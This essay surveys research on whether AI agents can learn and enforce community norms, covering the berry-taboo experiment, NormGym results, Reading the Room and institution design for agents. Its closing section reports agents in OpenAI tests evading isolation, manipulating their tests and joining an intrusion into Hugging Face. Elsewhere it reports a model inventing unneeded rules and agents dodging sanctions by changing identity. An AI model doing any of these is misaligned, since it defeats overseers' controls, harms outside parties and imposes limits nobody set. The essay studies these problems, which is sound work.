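An AI that follows an up-to-date rule can still go wrong where a community makes exceptions to it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes AI moderators that enforce a ban on slurs so rigidly that they also ban members of a minority who have reclaimed a slur. It argues that training an AI to satisfy individual preferences is likely to make it ignore or abuse shared norms. A person's rating of an answer records what that person liked and contains little information about what a community allows.

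### Learning to punish

Reinforcement learning can teach agents to follow and enforce fixed rules. Köster and colleagues put eight agents at a time in a small world with 24 kinds of berry. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent began earning only 1 point per berry. By then it might have eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which kind was poisonous.

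The agents could also fire a beam at one another. The shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. Some groups had a taboo against the poisonous berry. When an agent ate one, the software changed that agent's colour, and only the other agents could see the change. An agent that hit a marked agent received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

Groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. Groups with a taboo first learned to hit marked agents and then to avoid the berry, since a quick punishment is much easier to connect with its cause than a delayed illness. People also benefit from rules they can't explain. Some Latin American cooks add ash to maize because it is traditional. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease.

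Other groups also had a taboo against a harmless berry, which Köster and colleagues call a "silly rule". Agents in these groups punished each other more at first, but later they avoided the poisonous berry better than agents with only the useful taboo, probably because the silly rule had given them more practice at punishing and being punished. Some groups with one taboo went back to shooting agents that had done nothing wrong, which didn't happen in groups with two.

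But each correct punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points, and each mistaken one lowered it by 55, so groups with the silly rule scored higher overall only in the middle stages of training. The later journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), puts the result more strongly, reporting that the extra taboo improved overall returns.

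The software performed much of the institution's role in this experiment by setting the taboos, identifying offenders and rewarding agents for punishing them. Without that reward, an agent would have lost 20 points each time it enforced a rule. The taboos also stayed the same throughout a group's training, so the agents only had to learn the forbidden colours once. They learned to follow one code, which is a different skill from learning how to join a group with another code.

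### A newcomer in the café

NormGym tests whether an agent can join such a group. A newcomer enters a small simulated café where everyone else already follows a hidden norm, except for one agent that doesn't know it. Li and colleagues made the norms arbitrary so that a model couldn't rely on its general knowledge of good manners. There are 50 norms of four kinds:

| What the norm governs | Number of norms | Example |
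|---|---|---|
| Where agents may go | 12 | Everyone must leave by the left door |
| How or when they may move | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| How they queue | 16 | The queue starts one step to the left, then runs straight back from the counter |
| How they share space | 11 | Customers in orange, green and blue shirts sit in different areas |

Breaking the norm is always physically possible, but a red X appears over the offender for one step. Each violation carries a 20-point penalty, twice the reward for completing a goal. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it receives a picture of the café and a written description, chooses a move and writes down its current guess about the norm.

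The researchers then freeze the final guess and test the newcomer six times, three in the same café with people in new positions and three in another place, such as a bank or library. In each test it has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and the shortest route always breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes both goals without ever breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Goals completed, same layout | Success, same layout | Success, new layout |
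|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 49.7% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Opus 5 completed nearly all its goals but broke the norm in many tests. When GPT-5.6 Sol could identify the norm, it usually followed it, so its main difficulty was working out what the norm was. Language models had a similar problem with games, where they were much better at applying stated rules than at discovering hidden ones. Scores fell only slightly in a new layout, which suggests that successful models had learned a general rule instead of memorizing a particular route.

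The best model depended on the kind of norm. Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7% of tests with queueing norms, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With norms about sharing space, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 48.5% of tests, compared with 30.3% for Opus 5. Each model had only one learning period per norm, so luck may account for some of these differences.

NormGym's 88% score for people doesn't measure how a typical person would do, because Li and colleagues counted only the best performance on each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so each norm got about four attempts. If each attempt had a 41% chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed 88% of the time. Li and colleagues used the score only to check that people could solve the tasks, and it isn't evidence that the average person beats Opus 5.

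The researchers also trained reinforcement learning agents from scratch, one for each norm, for a million steps in the café. The better of two designs succeeded in only 12.7% of tests in the café and 2.0% in new layouts, even though it had trained on the same norm. The other design completed every task when the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, but only 10.7% of its goals with the penalties in place. The penalties may have taught it to do very little. Agents lose a tenth of a point at each step, so one that stands still for 100 steps loses 10 points. One that reaches both goals in 20 steps but breaks the norm twice loses 22.

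### Learning from other people's mistakes

Everyone in the café provides evidence about the norm. Every violation brings a red X, so a single unpunished move rules out any norm that forbids it. A newcomer could learn a lot by watching, without offending anyone.

The models made little use of this evidence. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after someone else's, and hardly at all after they saw others following the norm. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without punishment, but dropped the rule only after receiving a penalty itself. By contrast, most people in the study reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

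The way Li and colleagues connected the models to the game probably explains part of the difference. Other agents' violations appeared as marks in the picture. The newcomer's own violations also appeared in the text prompt, which recorded whether it had been penalised in recent steps. A fairer comparison would describe everyone's violations in the same words. The setup doesn't explain why one model overlooked 173 moves, because the text included the other agents' positions.

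Learning mainly from one's own mistakes is a serious handicap in a real community. For example, a care robot that had to break each rule before learning it would upset many residents.

The models also invented rules. Opus 5 worked out one queueing norm but added a required exit route and several forbidden areas. Of all the rules in its final guesses, 43% had no basis in the norm or the instructions. An unnecessary restriction does little harm if it only makes the newcomer take a longer route. It would matter more if the agent started correcting other people for breaking it. The newcomer in NormGym can only move or wait, so NormGym tests whether an agent follows norms but not whether it can enforce them.

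### Can models train for it?

Li and colleagues tried to teach normative competence to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Separate copies practised with each kind of norm, so a model tested on an unfamiliar queue had already practised with other queues. The researchers compared several exercises:

| Training exercise | Success with held-out norms | Goals completed |
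|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choose a permitted action | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judge whether another agent's action breaks the norm | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choose actions and judge others | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The 13.7% figure represents seven successes in 51 tests, three for each of 17 norms. Better task performance doesn't explain the gain, because the model that only practised choosing actions completed almost as many goals but succeeded in only one test. Practising both skills may therefore help, but the numbers are very small. Even after training, the models hardly changed their guesses in response to what other agents did.

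This is a weak test of what training could achieve. Each exercise gave the model a record of events up to some point and scored its next answer. The model wasn't rewarded for how well it learned over a whole visit, so it had no reason to practise gathering evidence. DeepMind's AdA, which learned unfamiliar game rules by experimenting, was trained on its results over several attempts and on far more tasks. Nobody has yet reported training a large model that way on social norms.

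### When nobody explains the rule

NormGym's sanctions are clearer than most. People often show disapproval by going quiet or leaving someone out, without giving a reason. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija et al., 2026) tested models in a community that behaves this way. Two agents running on GPT-5-nano discussed exam questions with a newcomer, Gemma 3 4B. The two agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise, they answered "No response."

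The newcomer got more questions right when it could read the others' reasoning, so it had something to gain by learning the norm. But it rarely followed the norm, even with a record of its last ten debates. Using Claude Sonnet in this set-up didn't solve the problem.

Wynn and colleagues then added a separate model to edit each message before the newcomer sent it. They tried several versions. One only imitated the other agents' style, and another wrote down the norm before editing. A third tracked what each agent seemed to believe, and a fourth compared messages that got replies with messages that didn't. Editing helped considerably, though the results varied with the model and the kind of norm.

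The editors had more trouble when the other agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced. In one community, the norm was to include a certain symbol, but individual agents also habitually used a triangle or the words "side" and "velmish". One editor described the norm as requiring all four. In general, the editors that followed the norm most reliably also copied the most habits.

Copying everything is a sensible precaution when it has no downside, because the real norm is sure to be included. Children often copy pointless actions too, but they do it less when it has a downside. To test whether models would also copy less, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents wordy habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The editors knew about the limit but kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B, the best editor, the newcomer's accuracy and its rate of following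 the norm both fell by more than half.

GPT-5.6 Sol handled a similar distraction better in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms it had mastered and gave everyone else in the café an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still succeeded in every test with six of the eight norms. This test was easier, because the model had already done well on those norms and the red X showed exactly which move was wrong. But the result suggests that a strong model can sometimes distinguish a norm from a habit.

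Wynn and colleagues conclude that scale and better prompts alone will not close the gap in normative competence. Opus 5 did better in NormGym than the small models, which rarely succeeded, and this gives some reason to doubt their conclusion. Hadfield co-authored both studies and the berry experiment, so tests by researchers outside her group would be valuable.

### Good rules or good members?

A classic economics study suggests that well-designed rules can sometimes make up for these weaknesses. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated markets with "zero-intelligence" traders, which made random offers and neither learned nor remembered anything. The market barred buyers from bidding more than the goods were worth to them and sellers from accepting less than their costs. Under this rule, the traders captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders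 did.

Suppose an item costs a seller 50 to supply, and one buyer values it at 80 and another at 40. If buyers bid at random but can't bid more than they value the item, the first buyer's bids will sometimes be high enough for the seller, but the second buyer's never will. Any sale therefore goes to the buyer who values the item more, although neither buyer has planned anything. When Gode and Sunder let traders make deals at a loss, the markets did worse.

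In mechanism design, economists and computer scientists design rules meant to make self-interested agents produce good results. Dignum and Dignum think developers of AI agents use it far too rarely. On this view, an institution's members don't need to understand or care about its rules, as long as they are forced to follow them or benefit from doing so.

But Gode and Sunder's traders needed so little ability because the software blocked forbidden offers and completed every sale. A trader couldn't send a buyer an empty box or come back under another name after cheating someone.

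An AI agent may be able to escape retaliation by changing its name. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat of permanent retaliation gives a patient trader a reason to cooperate. But if the trader can take a new name after each betrayal and find a new partner that starts by cooperating, it earns 5 points every round instead of 3, so it does better by cheating however patient it is.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) points out that operators can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent, which weakens the effect of reputation and sanctions. It therefore proposes holding an identifiable person or organisation responsible for each agent, with records of what the agent did and which model it used.

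Hadfield and her colleagues place more importance on the members, pointing out that for most of human history, groups have relied on individuals who voluntarily punish rule-breakers. Edelman and colleagues likewise fear that agents that can't perceive norms will weaken the informal understandings that institutions depend on. Formal rules can't replace all of these understandings, because nobody can write down every expectation in a workplace, let alone program a computer to check it.

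The berry experiment showed that self-interested members can enforce an institution's rules. Its agents sought only points, and they enforced the taboos because each correct punishment earned them 15. The disagreement is about what happens when enforcement brings no reward. It then becomes a social dilemma, as in the fishing village where everyone would rather someone else watched the boats. The institution must either find a way to reward its enforcers or have members who will enforce the rules without a reward.

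### Designing a journal for AI researchers

Törnberg works through the design of a scientific journal in which AI agents write and review the papers. He draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources through rules about membership, monitoring and sanctions. He proposes seven principles, most of which have a foreseeable weakness:

| Principle | Rule for the journal | Possible weakness |
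|---|---|---|
| Members contribute to what they use | Submitting a paper costs credits earned by reviewing | Quick, superficial reviews, or agents that trade favours |
| Authority is accountable | Editors keep their powers by performing well, and authors can appeal | Editors aim for a good rating, or established ones become too powerful |
| Separate tasks stay separate | Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound, and others decide how much attention it deserves | Separate decisions may be harder to coordinate |
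| Judgements are independent | Reviewers use different models and record their views before seeing others' | Different agents may still share the same errors |
| Criticism leads to correction | Agents earn rewards for repeating experiments and challenging papers | Unproductive challenges |
| People set the direction | People choose the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods | Agents pursue what is measured and neglect unexpected discoveries |
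| The institution learns | People test different rules and revise them | Rules that work alone may fail in combination |

Each position fits part of this design. The traders' approach works well for counting reviews and deducting credits, because a computer can do both. But recognising a superficial review takes judgement. Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews, which only works if the second set of reviewers does its job properly.

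He doesn't assume that rules from human institutions will work for AI agents. He also expects agents to develop their own informal practices, which may support the official rules or help agents get around them. He therefore proposes experiments in which matched groups of agents do the same work under different rules. Researchers can't do this with human societies, which differ in far more than their rules. He discloses that he designed and runs a real journal, MoltJournal, which applies five of the principles, but he doesn't report any results from it.

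These experiments would show how much the rules affect a given set of agents. To settle whether competence must lie in the agents or in the rules, researchers would also need to vary the agents. For example, they could run the same journal with agents that are good at recognising local norms and with others that are equally good at science but bad at recognising norms. If the two groups did equally well under some set of rules, that would favour those who trust in the design of the rules.

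### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents were taking cybersecurity tests inside OpenAI. According to Törnberg, they were supposed to work in isolation but discovered an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, shared discoveries, divided up the work and developed their own conventions. They also organised efforts to manipulate their tests. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the tests worked.

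The agents shared conventions among themselves and coordinated well enough to do things that isolated agents probably could not have done. But they failed to respect the limits on their task and the rights of a company outside the group. An agent can therefore fit in well with its companions while ignoring everyone else's rules, and this makes matters worse if the companions are doing something wrong.

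This is also a problem for the idea of normative competence. A newcomer that joined those agents and learned only from their behaviour might have concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was what members did. It would also have needed to recognise that the group had no authority to set that goal. NormGym and *Reading the Room* don't test this ability, because each has a single community whose norms the newcomer should adopt.

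Once the barriers between the agents had failed, OpenAI's rule depended on the agents' willingness to follow it, and hundreds of them didn't. One could object that the rule failed because the barriers did, since effective isolation would have prevented the coordination whatever the agents were like. That is a good argument for stronger barriers.

The other 500 or so agents didn't necessarily refuse, since some may never have learned of the plan or may have been busy with something else. The incident also can't show whether training on scored tasks made the agents behave this way. Their interest in how the tests worked resembles reward hacking on a larger scale, but no comparable group of agents with different training faced the same opportunity.
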